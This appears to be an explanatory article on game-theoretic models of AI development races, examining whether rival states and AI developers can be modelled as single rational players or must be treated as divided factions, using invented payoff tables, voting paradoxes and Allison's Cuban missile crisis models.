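# Formal models of internally divided states and developers in technology competition

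## The single-player assumption and a baseline race game

Formal models of technology competition use mathematics to describe how rival states or companies decide whether to rush a new technology or hold back. Economists built them to study patents, and international security scholars built them to study weapons. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), where the worry is that rivals will skimp on safety to arrive first. Most of the AI models treat each rival, whether a state or a company, as a single decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs. But governments contain parties, ministries and legislatures that disagree, and an AI developer has a board, investors, safety researchers and a sales team. Political scientists and organisation theorists have ways to model these internal divisions, and doing so can change the predictions considerably.

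### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number measuring how much a player wants an outcome, and it includes everything the player cares about, such as money, security, prestige and the fate of other people. When chance affects the outcome, the player multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds the results, so a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −30 has an expected payoff of 9 − 3 = 6.

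A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the rival does. An action is dominant if it is a best response whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone. An equilibrium need not be good for either player. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players have a dominant action, and both end up worse off than if neither had taken it. A coordination game has two equilibria, such as both holding back and both rushing, and each player wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

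Treating a state or a company as a unitary rational actor means assuming three things about it. First, it has one set of preferences, which rank outcomes consistently, so if it prefers a treaty to a race and a race to defeat, it prefers a treaty to defeat. Second, it has one set of beliefs, including a single estimate of how likely a disaster is. Third, it makes one choice, the best one by those preferences and beliefs, and the whole organisation carries it out. An actor with appalling goals can still be rational if it is consistent about them.

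### The baseline game

Two players, who may be states or developers, simultaneously choose whether to race or pause. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and to allow the use of different methods on the same case. They are not estimates about real AI.

- Winning the race is worth 10, and losing it 0.
- If both pause, each gets 5.
- If both race, each wins half the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%.
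- If only one races, it wins, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%.
- A catastrophe costs everyone C, and nobody collects a prize.

C is the catastrophe cost: how bad a player thinks an AI catastrophe would be, on the scale on which winning is worth 10.

If both players pause, each gets 5. If only one races, it wins 10 with probability 0.9 and loses C with probability 0.1, for an expected payoff of 9 − C/10. The player who pauses wins nothing and bears the same risk, so its expected payoff is −C/10. If both race, there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe, in which case each expects half of 10, and a 20% chance that each loses C. Each player's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × C, or 4 − C/5.

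| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | 5 | −C/10 |
| Player races | 9 − C/10 | 4 − C/5 |
| Race gain | 4 − C/10 | 4 − C/10 |

The race gain is what a player gains by racing instead of pausing. It is (9 − C/10) − 5 against a pausing rival and (4 − C/5) + C/10 against a racing rival, both of which equal 4 − C/10. A player therefore races if its C is below 40 and pauses if it is above 40, whatever the rival does. This result depends on the game's particular numbers, in which each racer adds ten percentage points of risk and racing adds 4 to the expected prize whether the rival races or pauses.

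Two players with C below 40 are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C = 30 for both, both race and each gets −2, although each would get 5 if both paused. Neither gains by pausing alone, because pausing against a racer gives −3. If both players have C above 40, they both pause without a treaty or inspectors.

Whether a player races depends as much on its beliefs about risk as on its values. If each racer adds a risk of q instead of 10%, the race gain becomes 5 − q(10 + C). Lowering q to 5% raises the cutoff for C from 40 to 90. An outsider who sees a player race therefore cannot tell whether it cares little about catastrophe or thinks catastrophe unlikely. In the baseline game, all players accept the stated probabilities and differ only in C.

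Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table of this kind in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) to present a pro-racing view that they then reject. They warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma, but the cutoff of 40 depends on the invented prizes and probabilities, and different values would change it.

### Whose C counts

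Each state now contains three factions, groups whose members share preferences and act together. The factions agree on the odds and on the value of winning but disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

| Catastrophe cost | Race gain | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | +3 | 5 | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| C = 30 | +1 | 5 | 6 | −3 | −2 |
| C = 90 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −9 | −14 |

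A faction is a hawk if its race gain is positive and a dove if it is negative, so each state has two hawkish factions and one dovish one. All three would rather see both states pause than both race. They disagree about what their own state should do when it controls only its own choice. The hawks would race even if the rival paused. The doves would pause even if the rival raced, because their payoff would be −9 from pausing and −14 from racing.

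A single-player model allows only one C per state, so the modeller has to choose how to derive it from the factions. The average of 10, 30 and 90 is 43.3, which gives a race gain of −0.3, so the state pauses. A majority vote goes two to one for racing. Using the C of the faction in office could give either result. The same factions with the same beliefs can therefore produce opposite predictions, depending on how the modeller reduces them to a single player. If both states follow the average, every faction gets 5. If both follow the majority, every faction gets less than 5, including those that voted to race.

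The single-player model can still work when a state's factions disagree. A state that always averaged its factions with the same weights would behave exactly like one player with C = 43.3. Problems arise when the weights change from one decision to the next, or when the state decides by some procedure other than averaging.

### The assumption in published race models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) introduced the field's founding model in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs, in which a disaster is worth 0 to everyone and "enmity" measures how much a team minds another team winning safely. In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more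 than skill. More information about the other teams can also raise it, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. The model describes each team only by its level of capability and its choice of how much safety to give up, without representing individual members.

With those payoffs, a disaster can never be worse than losing to one's worst enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, drops that restriction. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, either race towards artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which may be far above 1. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of experts, and a winner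 that paused never does. The capability gap between the states and the degree of technological uncertainty determine the odds of winning.

Each state then has two cutoffs instead of one. It pauses above the lower cutoff if its rival pauses, and above the higher one even if its rival races. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), the paper's formulas give cutoffs of about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. The baseline game has a single cutoff, at 4 times the prize.

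Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". When both states are below their lower cutoffs, only a mutual race is stable. Between the cutoffs, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above the higher cutoffs, both states pause. When one state is well ahead, there is also a lopsided case in which the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard gambles on overtaking it. A stable pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is less certain who would win.

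Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simpler and somewhat more pessimistic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual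 restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

The bad equilibrium therefore survives however large c becomes, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and a country whose rival is already accelerating has nothing more to lose by joining in. In the baseline game, the second racer doubles the risk, so a player who fears that risk enough will stop whatever the other does. The outcome thus depends heavily on how much a second racer adds to the danger, which is a question about the technology. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change. They also run the game over many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them and the countries earning returns until then. Restraint can then hold even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided steady development yields higher interim returns and AGI is unlikely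 to arrive in any given round.

Models of companies also treat each one as a single player. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives rises. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reports Dziuda's explanation that a firm that quits would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Similarly, players with C = 30 in the baseline game race for a payoff of −2 because quitting alone would give −3. In the working paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of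 doom reverses at the critical number of firms, so restricting computing power does not always make the race safer.

More recent models add time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until they stop for good. If the risk is high relative to the profits from going further, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development halts at a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again. Of the two outcomes it compares, racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low, only restraint is when risk is high, and both are at levels in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal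 progress.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan) models the United States and China as sovereign players, each trying to pre-empt the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two countries could sustain a pause while growing stocks of computing power make a secret breakout quicker. In an illustrative calibration, the pause could last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan explicitly takes national payoffs as given.

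Several of these models let the players differ from one another. Polborn (2025) gives them different valuations of the prize and finds that the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. But both models treat each player as a single actor, with no one inside it trying to slow it down.

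The omission matters most when measuring C, the perceived cost of losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising and that a stable moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes a March 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed. These are the views of researchers, voters and ministers, who have very different amounts of power over a national AI programme. Roussel and colleagues grant that public concern need not become policy, and they offer the governmental steps as evidence that it has begun to. However, signing a declaration requires a government to give up far less than a pause would.

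They list this simplification among their limitations: "We treat nations themselves as rational actors." They add that policy results from the actions of many people, who play "nested games" inside each nation. Their example is the American ruling party, which faces a presidential election every four years and may try to keep power by making short-term decisions that contradict the country's long-term interest.

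### Three departures from the single player

A non-unitary actor is a state or organisation that the modeller treats as several decision-makers, or as a process that need not behave like a single decision-maker. Adding such detail makes a model less clear, as Roussel and colleagues also point out, so it helps to know which kind of detail a case needs.

Members may have conflicting goals. Suppose that the C = 30 faction governs both states, and both race. The C = 90 faction then wins an election in one of them. That state pauses, the risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 10%, and the other government's payoff rises from −2 to 6, although neither the technology nor anyone's opinion has changed. To predict such a change, a modeller needs to know who the factions are and what rule they use to reach a decision. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm which can credibly commit to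 caution may also slow its competitors down, but the reliability of that commitment depends on how securely the people who made it hold power within the firm.

Delegation causes problems even when everyone in government agrees. Suppose a government made up entirely of doves, with C = 90, orders a pause, but the laboratories belong to a developer with C = 10 and a race gain of +3. The developer knows far more about its training runs than any official, and it prefers to keep racing quietly unless it expects a penalty worth more than 3. Abraham and colleagues rule this out at the start. They leave aside what firms do and "assume that countries guide these choices", so a country in their model that chooses the slower pace gets it.

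An organisation can also race out of routine, without anyone in it having decided to. A developer may begin each training run when the last one ends, give safety the same share of the budget as the year before, and bring a release forward whenever a competitor's product pulls ahead, all without anyone comparing 5 with 9 − C/10. If every employee's C rose from 30 to 90, the next run would still start on time until someone changed the schedule. Modelling such a developer requires knowing its rules and what triggers them, and a rival's threat or offer matters only if it triggers one of them.

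## Testing whether a group can be treated as one player

Before adding factions, agencies or routines to a race model, a modeller should check whether a single consistent player could have made the group's choices. This depends on the group's aggregation rule, the procedure that turns members' preferences into a group choice. If the rule always yields choices such a player could have made, the case doesn't need the added detail, because the modeller can put that player in the group's place and predict the same choices. If it doesn't, no value of C will correct a model that treats the group as one player.

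A consistent player meets three requirements:

- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. This is transitivity.
- If it picks X from a menu of X, Y and Z, it still picks X when Z drops off the menu.
- When outcomes are uncertain, it ranks gambles by their expected payoffs.

The analyst lists the options the group may face, including those nobody has proposed yet, and records how each member ranks them. The analyst then applies the group's decision rule to every set of two or more options and checks whether a single ranking explains all the results. The test should be repeated with the rankings that an election, a resignation or new evidence could produce, because a rule that passes with the current rankings may fail after such a change.

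*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992), a critique of Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, points out that treating a government as one rational actor is not enough to predict which policy it will choose. The assumption does imply that the government's preferences are transitive, which a modeller can check.

### Three rules applied to the same factions

The baseline factions, with C = 10, 30 and 90, have race gains of +3, +1 and −5.

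| Rule | Working | Choice | Single player who would choose the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 | Pause | C = 43.3, the mean |
| Majority | Two for racing, one against | Race | C = 30, the median |
| Unanimity | No agreement | Status quo continues | C = 90 if the state now pauses, C = 10 if it now races |

A state that maximizes the sum of its factions' payoffs can be treated as one player, and so can a state that decides by majority vote, though the player differs between the two rules. A state that requires unanimity cannot, because it keeps its existing policy when its factions don't agree. It therefore acts like its most dovish faction or its most hawkish one, depending on which policy it started with.

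The rules also respond to different changes. If the dovish faction's C falls from 90 to 70, its race gain rises to −3 and the sum becomes +1. A state that adds up its factions' payoffs then switches to racing, while a state that votes keeps racing. If instead the middle faction's C rises from 30 to 45, the vote flips to pausing, while a state that adds up payoffs keeps pausing because the sum only becomes more negative. Someone trying to influence the state would therefore want to know which rule it uses before deciding whom to persuade.

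The decision rule also affects how a state responds to new evidence about the technology. If each racer adds a risk of q, a state that decides by the sum pauses once q exceeds about 9.4%, while a state that decides by majority pauses only once q exceeds 12.5%. Between those figures, the first state pauses and the second races, even if their factions and evidence are identical.

### A cycle among three policies

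Majority preferences cannot be inconsistent when there are only two options. Suppose instead that the state can race (R), sign a treaty (T), or deny its rival advanced chips while slowing its own programme (D). The factions now disagree about whether the rival would honour a treaty and whether chip controls would work, which the baseline game does not allow.

| Faction | Ranking | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
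| C = 10 | R, D, T | The rival would break a treaty, leaving this faction with −1, and a mutual race is worth 2 |
| C = 90 | D, T, R | Chip controls work without trusting the rival, and a mutual race is worth −14 |
| C = 30 | T, R, D | A treaty would hold and be worth 5, while chip controls would fail and leave the state pausing alone, for −3 instead of −2 |

R beats D by two votes to one, with only the C = 90 faction opposed. D beats T and T beats R by the same margin. Each faction's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

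A person with these preferences would pay a small fee to swap T for D, another to swap D for R, and a third to swap R for T, ending up with T again and less money. A state that votes on the options in sequence does settle on one, but which one depends on the order. If R faces D first and the winner then faces T, T wins. Starting with D against T gives R, and starting with T against R gives D. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever controls the order of votes can choose the policy.

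### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can do so in general. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two members. No rule that turns the members' rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every combination of rankings that the members might hold. Majority voting fails, because the three rankings above give it no transitive result.
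- **Weak Pareto principle.** If every member ranks a treaty above racing, so does the group. A developer whose release schedule overrides everyone's wishes fails.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No member's preferences prevail on every pair of options whatever the others want. A state in which one president decides everything fails this condition and can meet the other three.

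The independence condition is the least obvious. Suppose a cabinet of five ministers chooses between racing, a treaty and chip denial by giving each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Three ministers rank racing first, the treaty second and chip denial third. The other two rank the treaty first, chip denial second and racing third. The treaty wins with 7 points, against 6 for racing and 2 for chip denial. The two ministers then come to doubt that chip denial would work and move it below racing. Racing now wins with 8 points to the treaty's 7, although no minister has changed their mind about racing versus a treaty.

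The cycle supplies the central step of a standard proof. Call a set of factions decisive if the group adopts any preference its members share, even when everyone else disagrees. By the Pareto principle, all the factions together are decisive. Suppose that the C = 10 and C = 90 factions are decisive as a pair. Both rank D above T, so the group must as well. If the group also ranks R above T, the C = 10 faction has prevailed alone, since the other two rank T above R. If it does not, transitivity requires it to rank D above R, and the C = 90 faction has prevailed alone. By independence, the faction that prevailed would still do so however anyone ranked the third option, and a further argument extends this to every pair of options. Repeating this step narrows any decisive set to one member, who is a dictator.

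A group can avoid the problem Arrow identified in two ways. Its factions may never hold the combinations of rankings that cause it, or its decision rule may use more information than rankings, as a weighted sum does when it accounts for how strongly each faction feels. The second way requires a common scale for comparing one faction's loss with another's gain. The baseline game provides this scale by assuming that every faction values winning at 10.

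### When members differ along one line

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black published the main condition on members' rankings that lets a group voting by majority be treated as one player. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as from slower to faster AI development, and each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked. If an odd number of members vote on pairs of options, the median member's favourite beats every alternative, and the majority's preferences are transitive.

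The cycle above breaks this condition. R, D and T run from fastest to slowest, but the C = 30 faction ranks both R and T above D, the middle option. Reordering the options does not help, because whichever one is in the middle is some faction's last choice. If the C = 30 faction came to see chip denial as a tolerable compromise and ranked T, D, R, then D would beat both alternatives and the cycle would disappear.

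Majority votes among the original baseline factions can never cycle, whatever policies the state considers. The factions differ only in C, so a policy with expected prize a and probability of catastrophe p is worth a − pC to each of them. The difference in value between two policies changes in only one direction as C grows. If the C = 30 faction prefers one policy, so does either every faction with a lower C or every faction with a higher C. A majority therefore always agrees with the C = 30 faction, on gambles as well as certain outcomes. A modeller who is confident that a state's members differ only in how much they fear catastrophe can replace the voting state with a single player without losing anything.

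That confidence is hard to justify once a policy has several parts. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority voting over options that vary along two or more dimensions, where each member prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal. He showed that some series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless the members' ideals happen to balance around a central point.

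For example, suppose a state sets both its pace of development and the severity of its chip controls, each from 0 to 100. A cautious faction wants a pace of 20 and controls of 20, a commercial faction wants 80 and 20, and a security faction wants 50 and 80. The table gives each faction's distance from the policy in force, so each faction prefers a lower number.

| Policy (pace, controls) | Cautious | Commercial | Security | Adopted by |
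|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | Starting point |
| 35, 50 | 33.5 | 54.1 | 33.5 | Cautious and security |
| 80, 70 | 78.1 | 50.0 | 31.6 | Commercial and security |
| 85, 60 | 76.3 | 40.3 | 40.3 | Cautious and commercial |

Each change benefits two of the three factions, but after three votes all three are worse off than at the start. All three would then vote to go back, and the sequence could begin again. McKelvey's result shows that such paths exist, but a state need not follow one. For that to happen, someone has to draft these proposals in this order, and the factions have to vote for each small improvement without considering later votes.

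### Inconsistent reasons for a single decision

Groups can also be inconsistent even when they face only two options and share the same goals. Suppose a state has a doctrine of racing only if its rival is racing and the risk is controllable. This doctrine suits a coordination game, such as the one in Abraham and colleagues' model, better than it suits the baseline game.

| Faction | Is the rival racing? | Is the risk controllable? | Should the state race? |
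|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every faction applies the doctrine correctly, yet majorities accept both premises while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For linked questions like these, no rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent group judgment.

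The state therefore has to choose a procedure. If ministers vote on the two factual questions and then apply the doctrine, the state races and has a clear justification, but two of the three factions think racing is the wrong action. If they vote directly on racing, the state pauses, although its own official findings meet both conditions for racing. A rival that had read only those findings would expect it to race. Black's result doesn't resolve the choice, because the factions disagree about facts. A model that gave the state one set of beliefs would implicitly assume one of the two procedures.

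### Rules that behave like one player

A state passes the test if it averages its factions' payoffs with fixed weights. It then acts like one player with the average C, however many policies it considers and however uncertain their outcomes, because the average of a − pC is a − p times the average of C. Suppose the doves (C = 90) have weight w and the two hawkish factions share the rest equally. The state's race gain is then 2 − 7w, so it pauses once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A modeller could represent a gradual rise in the doves' influence as a gradual rise in one player's C.

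John Harsanyi proved a partial converse in 1955. If the members and the group all rank gambles by expected payoff, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's payoff must be a weighted sum of the members' payoffs. The voting state in the baseline game fits this pattern, with all the weight on the C = 30 faction.

Some forms of bargaining also pass this test. Simon and van 't Veld's *Political Economic Processes and Collective Decision Making* describes the axiomatic approach, which predicts the outcome from conditions that any deal between rational parties should meet, without modelling the details of how they bargain. The best-known example is John Nash's solution, in which the parties choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over having no agreement. Suppose hawks and doves would gain 6 and 1 from a fast programme, 3 and 3 from a moderate one,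 and 1 and 5 from a slow one. The products are 6, 9 and 5, so they choose the moderate programme, and they would still choose it if the slow one were unavailable.

This holds only while the consequences of failing to agree stay the same. If the hawks' fallback improves by 2, the fast programme gives them a gain of 4 and the other side a gain of 1, while the moderate programme gives them 1 and the other side 3. The slow programme leaves the hawks worse off than no deal. The fast programme now wins, although neither side has changed its view of any programme. An outsider who didn't know about the fallback would see the state reverse its preferences for no apparent reason.

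Christopher Achen stated the general claim in the title of a 1988 conference paper, *A State with Bureaucratic Politics Is Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor*. As the examples here show, whether such a claim holds depends on how the bureaucrats combine their preferences, so infighting alone does not rule out a single-player model.

### Deriving the single player from the decision structure

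Modellers who do use one player often assume that its preferences are the average of the members'. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, object that it is unclear what real decision process, if any, corresponds to averaging. They propose a way to derive a company's utility function, a formula for how much it values each outcome, from its members and its decision structure. It has three steps:

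1. Convert each member's utility into a probability of approving a project. Members judge with some random error, so a member whose utility is u approves with probability 1/(1 + e^−u). That is 50% when u is 0 and about 95% when u is 3.
2. Combine the probabilities according to the structure. If two members each have a 50% chance of approving, unanimity gives 25%. Under polyarchy, where any one member can approve a project, the figure is 75%.
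3. Find the utility that would make one person, with the same kind of error, approve equally often. If the group approves with probability s, this utility is the logarithm of s/(1 − s).

With two members, the result under unanimity is close to the lowest of three numbers: one member's utility, the other's, and their sum. Under polyarchy it is close to the highest of the three, and neither result is an average.

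In Csaszar and Eklund's main example, one member values an outcome x at 5 + x and the other at −5 + 3x. The company is offered a bet with equal chances of 10 and −10. Under unanimity, the derived utility is −40 for a loss and 15 for a win, which gives an expected utility of −12.5. Under polyarchy, the derived utilities are −5 and 40, which give an expected utility of 17.5. The company would need at least a 73% chance of winning to accept under unanimity, but only 11% under polyarchy. The members acting alone would need 25% and 58%, so the company is more cautious than either member under unanimity and bolder than either under polyarchy.

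The 73% figure depends on the extra assumption that a function derived from choices about known outcomes also governs choices about gambles. If the two members vote on the bet itself when the chance of winning is 65%, it is worth 8 to one and 4 to the other by their own utilities, so they both approve about 98% of the time. The derived function gives the bet a value of −4.25, which implies that they almost always reject it. The two members therefore don't meet the expected-payoff requirement for being treated as a single player. This matters for AI races because nearly every choice in them is a gamble.

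Using race gains as the utilities avoids this difficulty because a race gain already includes the risk of catastrophe. The next table applies the method to the three baseline factions, starting from a pause. It assumes that their errors have the method's standard size, which is another invented number.

| Who must approve racing | Chance of racing | Implied race gain | Implied C |
|---|---|---|---|
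| All three factions | 0.5% | −5.4 | 94 |
| Any two factions | 70% | +0.8 | 32 |
| Any one faction | 99% | +4.4 | −4 |

If any faction can start the race by itself, the state behaves like a player with a negative C, one that would welcome a catastrophe. No faction would welcome one, but the state has three separate chances to start the race. These values of C hold only at the stated odds, and a modeller would have to recalculate them if the risk changed.

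Csaszar and Eklund argue that Arrow's theorem does not block their method, because Arrow showed that no structure can meet a certain set of desirable conditions, while they only describe the structure a company already has. That reply is fair for their purpose, but their method starts with a yes-or-no decision on one project at a time, so a cycle among three rival projects cannot appear. They leave majority voting to later work, along with laboratory tests of whether real groups behave as the derived functions predict.

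Their application to competition is more directly relevant to races. Two firms choose how much to produce while demand is uncertain. Output is highest when both are polyarchies, where any one member can approve a decision, and firms that require unanimity produce less. Both firms would earn more if they were cautious, but competitive pressure could push them towards the riskier structure. An AI developer might face similar pressure to let any one division approve a release. In a deeply divided company, where one member wants more of something and the other wants less, unanimity favours compromises, but in the example given even the most appealing compromise is approved only about 20% of the time.

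### How often real groups fail the test

Cycles are uncommon even among random rankings. If three members each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. The figure rises to about 9% for a very large electorate, and further with more options. Real members do not choose at random, and shared ideas about what the options mean tend to make their rankings more alike. The American political scientist William Riker argued in the 1980s that cycles and manipulation had shaped important decisions in American history. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's cases and concluded that the evidence did not show cycles.

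Governments are also less divided at the top than an even split among three factions would suggest. Bendor and Hammond cite an earlier critic of Allison, Stephen Krasner, who observed that presidents appoint people who share their values. They doubt that the American response to the missile crisis resulted from bargaining. By Allison's account, President Kennedy made the decision, and he and his closest associates preferred the blockade to the other options. His advisers may have disagreed mainly about what each option would achieve. Bendor and Hammond's argument relies largely on a rereading of Allison's book, and it concerns a short crisis that had the president's full attention. A programme of AI development lasts for years and needs budgets, permits and export rules from people the president did not appoint. The discursive dilemma could also arise among officials who share goals, because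 it comes from disagreements about facts.

A common reply to McKelvey is that institutions suppress cycles. A committee chair decides which proposals reach a vote, rules prevent members from reviving a defeated option, and separate committees deal with pace and chip controls one at a time. These arrangements explain why legislatures do not cycle endlessly through policies, but they do not make the majority's preferences consistent. In the cycle among R, D and T, a chair who always introduces the treaty last will produce a state that signs treaties year after year and looks firmly committed to restraint. A new chair who introduces racing last will produce a state that races, even though the factions and their views have not changed.

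An organisation's structure can affect its choices, just as the order of votes can. Bendor and Hammond note that a hierarchy determines who compares which options, so different structures can lead to different policies. Their example, from Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 American defence budget, is a proposal to replace the separate services with commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The Air Force and the Navy would still have disagreed about whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea, but within the all-out war command. The Air Force's internal dispute over tactical and strategic forces would have become a dispute between commands.

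Some theorists would still treat the state as a single player. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay modelled it as one maximising actor because he found this approach "the most fertile in plausible deductive consequences", though he admitted it was unrealistic. He feared that the alternative was a description of chaos that nobody could use to predict anything. Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?* replies that people compete to control a state under formal and informal rules, which shape their behaviour in predictable ways. The cycle example supports that reply. No single ranking explains what the state does, but anyone who knows the three factions' rankings and the order of the votes can predict its policy exactly.

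## Choosing the internal actors and the kind of decision process

If a state or developer fails the single-player test, the modeller has to decide which internal actors to include and how they reach decisions. Modellers usually start from an account of infighting. Suppose a newspaper reports that the security ministry wanted a pause, the commerce ministry wanted to race, and the president chose to race after a late phone call. Several models fit that report. The ministries may differ in how much they fear a catastrophe, or only in how likely they think it is. The president may have learned something from the call, or may have given way to a caller with powerful allies. These models predict different outcomes if the caller loses access or the evidence changes, so the modeller has to choose between them explicitly.

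### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison made this problem famous in *Essence of Decision* (1971). In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy consulted a group of advisers called the ExCom and ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Allison explained these events three times, each with a different model.

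- The rational actor model treats a government as a single rational player. On this account, the Soviet Union sent the missiles to improve its position in the nuclear balance, and the blockade signalled American firmness.
- The organisational process model treats a government as a set of large organisations that follow standard procedures. The US Air Force had a plan for bombing Cuba before an invasion, so it talked of some 500 flights when there were only about 40 known missile sites.
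- The governmental politics model treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests. On this account, Kennedy had to rule out inaction and diplomacy because looking weak would have cost him the confidence of his administration, his reputation in Congress and votes for his party in the coming elections.

Even with a detailed record, it is hard to tell which model fits. Allison's organisational account includes a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba, which he blamed on a dispute between the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency over who would control the flights. That dispute could just as easily illustrate the governmental politics model. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, rechecked the chronology and found that engine failure and bad weather accounted for five of the ten days.

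### Four questions about the decision process

Bendor and Hammond classify models of policymaking by four questions:

1. Does one actor decide, or do several?
2. If there are several, do they have the same goals?
3. Are they perfectly rational, or do they have limited attention and reasoning power?
4. Do they have complete information? This means that they know everyone's payoffs, what everyone has done so far and what will follow from any set of moves.

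The answers give twelve kinds of model. The table also shows where Allison's three might belong.

| | Perfectly rational, complete information | Perfectly rational, incomplete information | Imperfectly rational, complete information | Imperfectly rational, incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 1a: rational actor | 1b | 2a | 2b |
| Several, same goals | 3a | 3b | 4a | 4b: organisational process? |
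| Several, conflicting goals | 5a | 5b: governmental politics? | 6a | 6b: either of these two? |

Their definition of complete information is strict. The baseline game belongs in 1b because its players know the odds of a catastrophe but not whether one will happen. Many game theorists would say this game has complete information, since the players know each other's payoffs.

The middle row is easy to overlook. Suppose everyone in a state has C = 90 and the government orders ten laboratories to pause. If each laboratory independently has a 3% chance of missing the message, there is a 26% chance that at least one continues work. A rival might interpret this as bad faith or a split in the government, even though everyone wanted to pause.

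Parts of Allison's account would put both the organisational process model and the governmental politics model in 6b. The organisational process model seems to belong in 4b because its officials follow simple rules in a confusing world, but its agencies also have conflicting goals. They try to expand, and they steer their leaders by presenting one real option between two extremes. The governmental politics model seems to belong in 5b because its players make complex calculations about how to gain influence, but they also misunderstand one another, notice choices too late and change policy in small steps with little analysis.

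This overlap makes the two models hard to test against each other. If a developer keeps training after its board orders a pause, the cause might be a slow procedure or a research division protecting its budget. An investigator could look for evidence of either cause, but if both models allow both, finding it would not favour one model over the other.

### A fair test for the single actor

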